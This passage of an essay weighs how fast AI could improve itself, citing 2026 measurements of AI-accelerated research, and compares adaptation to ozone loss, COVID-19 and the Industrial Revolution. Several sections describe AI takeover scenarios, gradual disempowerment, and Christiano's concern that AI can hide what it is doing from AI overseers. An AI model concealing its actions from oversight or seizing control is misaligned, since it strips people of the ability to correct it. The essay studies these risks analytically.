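AI's history is too short for past cases to reveal much, so forecasts rely on reasoning about how AI works. Good's idea of a machine that designs a better machine is still central to the argument. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, quote an earlier version of it from 1959. Good thought that a mechanical brain would be of little use until it was close to some critical size, and that the world would then go very quickly from having no good machines to having many superb ones.

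This combines two events that Ben Garfinkel, who questioned the ancient growth figures, has since separated. One is a jump, in which AI goes from limited use to roughly human ability in a single step. The other is a later explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates. An explosion could follow gradual progress to human ability, and a jump might not make later progress any faster. The record of past inventions is useful evidence about jumps but has little bearing on explosions, because no earlier invention could do the research needed to improve itself.

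### Could AI jump to human ability?

The best-known argument for a jump compares humans with chimpanzees. Their ancestors separated about six or seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms, and a human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's and is only about three times as large. Yet humans have built cities and flown to the Moon. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that general reasoning has a threshold, where a modest improvement in a mind enormously increases what it can do. A company that used somewhat more computing power, or fixed one flaw in a design, might cross the threshold unexpectedly.

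AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives a good reply. Evolution favoured animals that survived and reproduced, and by that standard early humans may not have been far ahead of other apes. If evolution had favoured science and engineering all along, it might well have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were fairly good at both. AI companies do aim for useful abilities, so they should find the intermediate stages that evolution skipped.

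AI Impacts also suspects that humans owe much of their success to language and shared knowledge, and less to individual brains. Scerri and Will's account of early Africa supports this, because innovations there built up once groups were larger and better connected, with no change in mental ability. This weakens the case for a threshold in the brain but suggests one in group size. Copies of an AI model could share what they learn almost instantly, so they might reach such a threshold much faster than scattered bands of foragers did.

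Copying could also cause a sudden rise in the total amount of thinking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company trains a model on 100,000 chips and needs eight chips to run one copy. On the day training ends, the company can use the same chips to run 12,500 copies. If each copy works ten times as fast as a person, and for all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, together they do the work of 525,000 people.

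But nearly every product, especially software, costs much more to develop than to copy, and jumps are still rare. AI Impacts explains that a new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but it replaces one that was almost as good. In the same way, the 12,500 copies would replace thousands of copies of a slightly worse model. Copying can make an existing jump much bigger, but it's hard to see how it could cause one.

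Steady progress can also feel like a jump. In Sandberg's model, observers barely notice machine intelligence until it nears the human range. Chess programs took about thirty years to go from beating amateurs to beating the world champion in 1997, and most people paid attention only at the end. By 2024 the best program was rated 3,643, while the highest rating a human had ever reached was 2,882. Shah and colleagues put the program's expected win rate against that player at 98.8%. When a machine crosses the human range in months instead of decades, people are much as surprised but have far less time to respond.

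### How fast could AI improve AI?

An intelligence explosion could start with small improvements rather than a sudden jump in AI ability. AI speeds up research a little, the research produces better AI, and the better AI speeds up research more. AI Impacts objects that feedback loops like this are common and very rarely run fast enough or long enough to dominate everything. Its researchers said they would take the argument more seriously if quantitative models predicted very fast growth.

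Such models now exist, and most of them depend on $r$, the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of the research effort put into it. Suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency then doubles the research effort, so progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

The evidence doesn't settle whether $r$ is above 1. Shah and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Ege Erdil and others that estimated $r$ at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be above 1. In four other fields with poorer data, the median estimates were above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The simple model treats thinking as the only input. Researchers also have to test their ideas on expensive chips, which would slow the loop, but companies keep buying more chips, which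 would speed it up.

Forecasters have estimated how quickly this could happen. In 2023 Tom Davidson gave a median estimate of three years between AI that could do 20% of human cognitive work and AI that could do nearly all of it. In 2025 he and Tom Houlden, writing for the research group Forethought, estimated about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, also writing for Forethought, thought it more likely than not that AI would produce at least a century of technological progress in a decade. AI researchers surveyed by Grace and others were more cautious, giving a median chance of 20% that explosive growth would follow within two years of machines that outdo people at every task.

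AI Impacts measured jumps in inventions by the extra years of progress they brought. By that measure, making ten years of AI progress in one year would be a jump of nine years, which is small compared with 2,085 for the Atlantic telegraph. But AI changes a lot in ten years. In 2016, a program had just beaten one of the world's best Go players, and no program could write a coherent page on an arbitrary subject.

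### The case for continuity

Christiano's argument that worse versions usually come first applies to research too. AI that makes researchers 50% faster should arrive before AI that makes them ten times faster. In the same 2018 essay, he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, about six times the present rate, so even a slow takeoff would be fast by historical standards. But people would see it coming, because AI would have transformed the economy before anyone built a superintelligence.

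Shah and colleagues make a related assumption, which they call approximate continuity. They expect general ability to rise fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort. The assumption allows for surprises that are not too large, too frequent or too general. A surprise is too large if a model goes in a single step from being completely unable to do a task to doing it reliably.

Part of their evidence is that large jumps are rare in technologies many people are working to improve. The rest is that AI scores on broad collections of tests have been fairly predictable. Owen (2024) extrapolated these scores across a tenfold increase in computing power and was off by at most 20 percentage points. Gadre and others predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the computing power used to train it.

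Individual tasks are less predictable, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct. Two examples were GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a reasoning task chosen for being hard for language models. Each improvement came with roughly ten times as much computing power, an unusually large increase between models.

Some apparent leaps also depend on how people keep score. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a model gets each step right with probability $p$. Its chance of finishing without a mistake is

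$$P(\text{success}) = p^{50}.$$

The model finishes the task 0.5% of the time at $p = 0.90$, 8% at 0.95, and 61% at 0.99. The same improvement looks modest when measured by correct steps but like a sudden jump when measured by finished tasks. Shah and colleagues concede that this explanation is only partly reassuring, because people usually care about finished tasks.

They find thresholds the most convincing argument for a future jump. For instance, asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering helps only if the model is large enough. But at the size where the method starts to help, it is only slightly better than asking for the answer directly, so overall performance still rises smoothly. They worry more that an outsider could discover a technique that makes models already in wide use much more capable overnight.

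Approximate continuity also doesn't limit how fast AI could improve in calendar time. If AI takes over AI research, the amount of research could shoot up, and ability would then rise just as fast while staying on the same trend relative to research. Shah and colleagues see a significant chance that this would look like a large jump in calendar time. Their assumption could therefore hold throughout a hard singularity.

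### Normal technology and gentle singularities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a different argument for a soft outcome in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects. But they treat inventing AI methods, building products and adopting those products as separate steps. They expect adoption to take decades, because people and organisations change slowly, and to take longest where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals. They also doubt that greater intelligence always brings greater power. For example, they expected AI to forecast elections little better than trained people, because so much depends on chance.

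In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" but expected people to get used to each new wonder and then take it for granted. He predicted that AI would probably start producing new insights in 2026, and it did. But he also imagined AI helping researchers do a decade's work in a year, or even a month. People can get used to one wonder a year, but ten years' worth in a month would probably not feel gentle.

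Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues in the 2026 newsletter *Import AI 458* that AI can't be a normal technology if it keeps advancing as he expects. He compares AI to a 3D printer that can print a finer print head for itself, and predicts that by December 2028 AI will design its own successors.

Clark also describes how quickly Anthropic's staff adopted AI. He went on paternity leave in November 2025, and by the time he returned in late February, some of his colleagues had stopped writing code and were directing Claude and checking its work instead. American factories, by comparison, took decades to reorganise around electric motors.

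The argument from slow adoption is weakest when applied to AI companies, which build the tools themselves, learn to use them early and can check much of the resulting code automatically. An intelligence explosion needs rapid adoption only inside those companies. AI could still be improving AI even if hospitals and ministries were decades behind in using it.

### What the 2026 measurements show

The largest improvement came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that come without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle, but the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. The setup alone made a difference of about 30 points, so changing how people run a model can matter as much as using a new one.

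ARC-AGI-3 clearly shows fast progress, but it may not show a jump. The rise took eight months and several new models. A puzzle that requires many correct moves can also turn a moderate gain in reliability into a huge gain in score, as in the 50-step example. And because the test was new, there was no earlier trend to measure a jump against.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has a measure with a longer history, called the time horizon. It is the length of software task, measured in hours of work for a human expert, that a model completes about half the time. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reports that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, then every 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Progress was speeding up but without any very large jumps, even though companies had greatly increased the scale of training.

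The horizon then rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about twelve hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. That is 1.26 doublings, which would have taken 170 days at the 2025 rate but took about 76, so the model was roughly three months ahead of the trend. Against the older rate of one doubling every 210 days, it was about six months ahead. Cotra had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this far too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

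Even that small jump may not be real. The test had few long tasks left that could distinguish between strong models, so the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the 7.4 hours predicted by the 2025 trend. The problem has continued with newer models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A real jump would therefore be harder to recognise now than a few years ago.

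The most direct evidence of a feedback loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 40 tests into a single score. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate, and faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

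If total progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons. Progress comes partly from better software and partly from more computing power. If computing power used to supply a share $s$ of progress and hasn't sped up, software progress must have accelerated by a factor of

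$$\frac{2 - s}{1 - s}.$$

This is 2.5 if $s$ is a third and 3 if $s$ is a half, which matches the range Cotra suggests. Better software comes from researchers' work and from experiments on chips. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments is unchanged, tripling software progress takes nine times as much work from researchers. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and gets a range of four to nine, then raises her guess to about ten because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use them up. Anthropic's staff informally estimated that internal models made them about twelve times as productive.

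The estimates are uncertain at every step. METR's figure of two could be from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. With 1.4, the same arithmetic implies that AI multiplies researchers' work by only about three. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. But a threefold speed-up would still mean the loop has started, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from getting faster over the next year.

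AI research doesn't yet run by itself. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

Mathematics may show what faster progress looks like. Christiano argued that AI produced more advances in mathematics in October 2026 than the field had made in the previous decade (Nichols, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*). He asked what would happen if the same happened in machine learning. He thinks the two fields are alike in many ways, though machine learning is messier and depends more on scarce computing power. It also attracts far more money.

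### Why use lags behind ability

Most organisations have changed much less than AI test scores have. In December 2026, US Census Bureau survey figures showed about a quarter of American businesses using AI. In a McKinsey survey published in August, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

Slow habits and long purchasing procedures are part of the reason, but the models still lack abilities that many jobs require. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but agrees with sceptics that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes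 them less productive at work.

An AI model's usefulness could jump even if each of its skills improved smoothly. If a job requires twenty skills, a model can be superb at nineteen of them and still be unable to replace the person who does the job. Test scores would then shoot up while employment barely changed. A later model that acquired the missing skill could do the whole job, and would be far better than a person at most of it from the first day.

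AI Impacts replies that people can usually supply whatever a machine lacks, so its usefulness rises gradually as they hand over more of the work. That seems right for most offices. Clark's colleagues did roughly this when they stopped writing code and started checking it. The argument is weaker once people can no longer keep up with the machine. If AI does a year's research in a week and someone needs a month to check it, the company has to choose between waiting and trusting the result.

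### The four tests

AI would bring a hard singularity only if a rapid improvement in a laboratory changed life for nearly everyone. Existing AI hasn't changed life that deeply. A system that could do almost any mental work better than people would overturn much of what they know about earning a living, though perhaps less of what they know about raising children.

Economic change might reach people slowly, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give, but AI could also affect everyone without their adopting it. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes Christiano's definition of an AI takeover from his Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November. Systems with their own goals would control what happens on Earth, and ordinary people, or even a US president, could no more stop them than a private citizen can stop the US military. Such a takeover would reach nine in ten people whether or not they had ever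 used AI. The scenario assumes that these systems would have harmful goals and be able to act on them, which a measured speed-up in research can't show.

The speed test depends on how long the change would take and on which response people need. The table divides three possible durations by three response times. One year is the timescale on which Christiano sees a serious risk. Three years is Davidson's median, and twenty years stands in for the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

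| Response | Time needed | Ratio if the change takes 1 year | 3 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI companies against theft | 1 year | 1.0 | 3.0 | 20 |
| Pass a law like the EU's AI Act | 3.3 years | 0.3 | 0.9 | 6 |
| Agree a treaty like the one on nuclear weapons | 23 years | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.9 |

The one-year figure for security is the upper end of an estimate by Christiano, which *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports as at least months and possibly six to twelve months. The AI Act was proposed in April 2021 and entered into force in August 2024. The treaty's 23 years run from the first atomic bomb to 1968. If the change takes a year, a treaty that takes as long as the nuclear one would come far too late without advance warning. Even a twenty-year change would finish slightly before such a treaty was ready.

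AI could speed up some responses. Shah and colleagues expect AI to do a growing share of safety research, so that people could do many years of preparation in a short time. That would help with testing and design, but it wouldn't speed up a parliamentary vote. People would also have to trust AI systems to check other AI systems. According to Nichols, Christiano describes this as a problem because AI can hide what it is doing.

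### A disaster that many people predicted

There have been many warnings about AI. Good wrote about an intelligence explosion in 1965, Vinge gave a range of dates in 1993, and in 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and company heads signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The lectures in Toronto were the most direct warning yet. Christiano said the chance of an AI takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. In an interview the following week (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than 1%, and put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps a third if nothing slowed development.

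Christiano has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he gave these figures as a private citizen. They are notable partly because he had long expected AI to take off fairly gradually, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). In the slow takeoff he described in 2018, AI would transform the economy before superintelligence arrived. If superintelligence arrived within a year, while three-quarters of American businesses didn't use AI at all, AI would have skipped most of that stage.

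Other forecasters disagree about the date. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a discussion in which Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would make AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 forecast, put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027.

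The warnings can still be useful despite this disagreement. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference between their probabilities mattered little and that the world needs a plan either way. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan should work whether or not superintelligence comes in 2027. Better security at AI companies meets that standard because it would be worth having at any date.

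A break that many people predicted could still be hard by the definition used here, if the warnings didn't give people enough time to respond. If the usable warning began with the statement of May 2023 and superintelligence arrives in late 2027, people would have had about four and a half years. That is enough time to pass a law like the AI Act, but not to agree a treaty if it takes as long as it did for nuclear weapons. Counting from Good's warning in 1965 would give more than sixty years, but hardly anyone with the power to act believed him at the time.

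A warning can also fail when people believe it but have no remedy, as happened with the Black Death. People are better placed with AI, because they already know some useful measures, such as stronger security, outside testing and slower development. But nobody has shown how to control a superintelligence reliably. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of working, and doubts that companies and governments could yet notice when things were going wrong and respond properly.

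Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training methods until they can prevent others from stealing those methods. Constantin reports that Christiano admits few people share this view. Christiano also thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. The companies could stop quickly once they decided to, so most of the delay in this response would come from persuading people that it is necessary.

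## Does a gradual change leave enough time to adapt?

Persuading people takes time even when a danger builds slowly. Calling a singularity "soft" means assuming that people with enough time and warning will use them to adapt. People did adapt when the ozone layer was thinning, but they mostly failed to do so before COVID-19.

### Two warnings

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift upwards and destroy the ozone layer. The United States and a few other countries soon banned most CFC sprays, but other uses kept growing. In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s.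 In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve CFC use by the end of the century. Later amendments banned nearly all CFC use, from 1996 in rich countries and from 2010 elsewhere.

The response to ozone loss took 36 years from the first warning to the worldwide ban, including the famous two years between the discovery and the treaty. That was fast enough because the damage was slower. In 2009 a team led by NASA's Paul Newman simulated a world without controls and found that two-thirds of its ozone would be gone by 2065, 91 years after the warning. The speed ratio, 91 years divided by 36, is therefore about 2.5.

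The pandemic warning was just as clear. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board published *A World at Risk* in September 2019, about three months before doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cases of COVID-19. The board, which the World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) had set up, described a "very real threat" of a fast, lethal respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people. The report gave no date, but it listed seven things for leaders to do and set targets for September 2020. By the end of that month, COVID-19 had killed about a million people.

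Governments had heard most of this before. In its review of the disaster, *Covid-19: Make it the Last Pandemic*, an independent panel counted 16 reports by at least 11 high-level panels and commissions since 2009. Most of their recommendations were never carried out.

Governments had another chance to act once the outbreak began. WHO learned of it on 31 December 2019 and alerted every government on 5 January. The virus's genome was public by 11 January. On 30 January, when WHO declared an international emergency, there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. According to UN News' *Top COVID probe urges bold overhaul of pandemic prevention measures*, the panel called February 2020 "a lost month" because many more countries could have acted.

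### Why one warning worked

Cost alone doesn't explain the difference. The US Environmental Protection Agency expected the ozone treaty to cost the country about $21 billion and save it trillions, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board estimated that preparing for a pandemic would cost $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries, or at most about $15 billion a year worldwide. The independent panel expected the pandemic to cost $10 trillion in lost output by the end of 2021. Preventing 1% of that loss would have paid for more than six years of preparation.

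The number of people who had to act matters more. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Households only had to buy a different spray can. Pandemic preparation needs laboratories, hospitals and trained staff in nearly every country, and a health minister who pays for them may leave office before seeing any benefit. By July 2019, 59 countries had written national plans and 51 had worked out what theirs would cost, but none had fully funded its plan.

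The ozone negotiators also had substitutes that were almost ready. Pumps and other gases could replace CFCs in sprays. For refrigerators, DuPont had looked into alternatives in the 1970s, shelved the work around 1980 because customers wouldn't pay more, and resumed it in 1986 when regulation seemed likely. So the prospect of a treaty helped produce the substitutes that made it affordable. A vaccine, by contrast, can't be finished before the virus appears. The first well-tested COVID-19 vaccines came about 11 months after the genome, which was very quick, but the virus had spread around the world in less than three months. Until the vaccines arrived, countries had to rely on testing, tracing and isolation.

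When governments acted on ozone, scientists agreed on the measurement, which anyone could follow from year to year, but not yet on the cause. The research flights that did most to settle why the hole formed over Antarctica were still under way when the negotiators met in Montreal. With pandemics, experts agreed on the danger, but no single number got visibly worse each year. The available preparedness scores, including a leading index on which the United States had the highest overall score, didn't predict how well countries would cope.

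The earlier definition of a usable warning is therefore too broad. Many governments believed the pandemic warnings and knew roughly what to prepare for, since they had repeatedly promised to follow the reports' advice. They also needed a reason to pay before the disaster instead of after it.

Recent harm can give people a reason to act. South Korea had a damaging outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, in 2015, and it contained the next potential outbreak in 2018. This is encouraging for dangers that come in small versions first, but a hard singularity may come with no smaller version to learn from.

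### Who pays while everyone adapts?

Even a successful adaptation can be very hard on the people who live through it. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named one such period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Allen reports that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and wages by 123%.

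He explains both halves by the supply of capital. New machines and growing cities needed a great deal of it, and extra labour could do little to replace it. Workers saved almost nothing, so the money had to come from landlords and capitalists, who saved less than a fifth of their income. The profit rate rose from about 10% to more than 20%, and the higher profits paid for more investment. By mid-century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and wages began to keep up with output.

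Crafts (2020) disputes several of the figures in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*. He recalculates the rise in output per worker by the same method and gets 39%. He also points out that the 12% wage figure does not use Allen's own cost-of-living index.

| Estimate for 1780 to 1840 | Increase |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, as Allen gives it | 46% |
| Output per worker, as Crafts corrects it | 39% |
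| Real wages, Charles Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, with Allen's cost-of-living index | 18% |
| Real wages, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

Clark's figures show hardly any pause. Allen and Crafts both reject those figures, and Allen adds that even Clark's wage series shows a pause when read year by year.

Allen and Crafts also disagree about whether employers took a larger share of income. Allen estimates that labour's share fell from 56% in 1800 to 44% in 1860, while Crafts estimates that it rose slightly, to 60%. They differ because the goods workers made got cheaper faster than the goods they bought. A mill worker's wage could buy more cotton cloth every year but the same amount of bread. Crafts correctly measures labour's share using the prices of what Britain produced, and he concludes that profits grew mainly at the expense of landlords.

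Bread prices mattered more to a family living on the wage. Even on Crafts's preferred figures, output per worker grew about 1.6 times as much as real wages between 1770 and 1840, though the gap had narrowed by 1850. He gives a good reason not to call this a failure. The population was growing so fast that real wages would have fallen by about a quarter if population growth had still affected them as it had before.

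The Industrial Revolution was soft for the species, but a person who started work in 1780 would probably have died before the gains arrived. Britain as a whole could wait sixty years for its stock of capital to catch up, but that was too long for a weaver who had rent to pay every week. Some people also fared worse than the average and lost outright, such as the handloom weavers, whose earnings collapsed as power looms spread.

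Something similar needn't happen every time machines take over work. If total output doubles while labour's share falls from 60% to 50%, workers' total income still rises by two-thirds. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that a falling labour share accounted for 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They expect more automation to raise wages in all twelve rich countries they studied. But in their model, once labour's share falls past a certain point, further falls lower wages, so rising pay is weak evidence that a transition will end well for workers.

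### Do abrupt changes announce themselves?

If people are slow to act on forecasts, a warning signal from the system itself would help. In 2009, Marten Scheffer and several colleagues drew wide attention in *Nature* to one possible signal, called critical slowing down. A system near a tipping point often takes longer to recover from small shocks.

A ball in a bowl is the usual picture. If someone nudges it, it rolls back to the bottom. As the bowl gets shallower, the ball returns more slowly, and once the bowl is flat it doesn't return. Suppose $x_t$ is a lake's distance from its normal state in week $t$, and a fraction $\varphi$ of any disturbance is still there a week later. Then

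$$x_{t+1} = \varphi x_t + \text{new shock}, \qquad \text{variance of } x = \frac{\sigma^2}{1 - \varphi^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the weekly shocks. The tipping point is at $\varphi = 1$.

| $\varphi$ | Weeks for a disturbance to halve | Variance, as a multiple of $\sigma^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

An observer who knows nothing about lakes could watch for two signs. Each week's value becomes more like the last, and the swings get larger.

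The signs are much less reliable in practice. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) reports simulations in which an alarm sensitive enough to catch 90% of approaching transitions also went off in about half of the stable cases. If ten lakes in a hundred were near a tipping point, the alarm would catch nine of them but also flag 45 of the 90 safe ones, so only one alarm in six would be genuine.

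Looking back at known collapses makes the method seem better than it is. Some systems collapse through a run of bad luck, without having become less stable. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) shows that the data before these chance collapses can have the same patterns as data from a system losing stability, because a system that crosses a threshold by chance must first move towards it. A researcher who studies only collapses will find plenty of signals, but they may be useless for predicting which system will collapse next.

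The method also misses cases. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) reviewed the field in *Early warning signals* and concluded that some sudden shifts happen without critical slowing down, and that slowing down can occur without a sudden shift. In systems with many interacting parts, the signs may appear only very close to the threshold, according to *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026). *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) describes how, when one system tips another, it may be possible to predict the first event but not the second. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) found no signal that would let a beekeeper save a colony in time.

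Laboratory results are better. In *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021), the signals gave no false alarms in a heated device where sound can suddenly build into a strong, steady oscillation. But the faster the experimenters pushed the device towards the threshold, the less warning they got, which is a reason to worry about hard singularities.

Critical slowing down may still help warn of sudden changes in ice sheets or fisheries, which have long records and frequent small shocks. It would not have helped with the atomic bomb, because no existing system was becoming unstable in 1938. Scientists had made a new discovery that statistics on ordinary explosives could not have revealed.

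### Slow change that ends badly

Some writers think a change could stay gradual throughout and still end in catastrophe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen with AI, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions can't run without them. Companies need workers, who then have money to spend. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and they see mass education and wider political rights partly as results of that need. If AI does the work, institutions no longer need people, and a government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want.

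Oil states are a partial test of whether institutions last when governments need their citizens less. Governments that rely on oil revenue tend to answer less to their citizens, but Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions can apparently outlast the need that helped create them, at least for half a century.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even get richer while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer get basic necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The first could easily hide the second, since the economy would look healthy on the usual measures.

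People might notice a gradual change and still fail to stop it. A company that keeps humans in charge of every decision may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that protects its workers may fall behind its rivals. Companies that profit from AI can also spend that money to influence voters and lawmakers, which makes the next restriction harder to pass.

The speed ratio treats response time as fixed, which is a problem if losing influence also slows the response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a loss of human influence takes 40 years and an effective response would take 20 if it began today. The ratio is 2, so people could apparently wait 20 years before starting. But if lost influence doubles the response time every ten years, a response that begins after $t$ years needs $20 \times 2^{t/10}$ years, while only $40 - t$ remain. The two are equal after about seven years, and a response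 that begins later would finish too late. One that begins in year ten, for example, would take 40 years, with 30 left.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a different slow route in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She contrasts "decisive" risks, in which one overwhelming event causes the damage, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms add up until they cross a threshold. In her main scenario, manipulation, security failures, surveillance, economic disruption and lost rights gradually weaken society, and a further shock then brings it down. Because the collapse may be quick even after a slow build-up, decades of apparent adaptation would not guarantee a soft outcome.

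Her comparison is with a frog that stays in slowly heating water until it boils. Real frogs generally jump out.

### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026) makes much the same objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He argues that both accounts include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out most of the feedback that would slow the decline. People in these scenarios lose their jobs, influence and rights without much of a fight. Historically, people have fought back, as the machine-breakers did in 1811 and the farm workers who smashed threshing machines did in the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance in strikes by screenwriters, hunger strikes outside AI companies and attempts to sabotage training data. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were.

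He also doubts the change would be uniform. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and different ideas about what governments owe their citizens, so disempowerment might advance in one and stall in another. This seems right, and uneven change would give people in slower regions a chance to learn from the faster ones.

His examples of resistance are less reassuring. He concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. Resistance is therefore likely to be most effective early, while the harm still looks small. Resistance seems more plausible than a smooth slide into powerlessness, but it may still fail.

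Jedlička suggests that society could change suddenly before a technological singularity arrives, because people believe one is close. He calls this a "social singularity". A bank run works in a similar way. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its accounts were sound. With AI, the belief could also prevent the technological singularity, because frightened people might stop the technology.

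By the four tests, most such upheavals would be hard only locally. A revolution in one country can overturn life there within weeks, but Jedlička's point about differences between countries suggests that the rest of the world would react at other times and in other ways. The exception would be a reaction that itself crosses borders. If one nuclear power became convinced that a rival was months from superintelligence, it might attack the rival's data centres, whether or not the belief was true. Even if the technology had been improving smoothly for years, its progress would have given no warning of the war.
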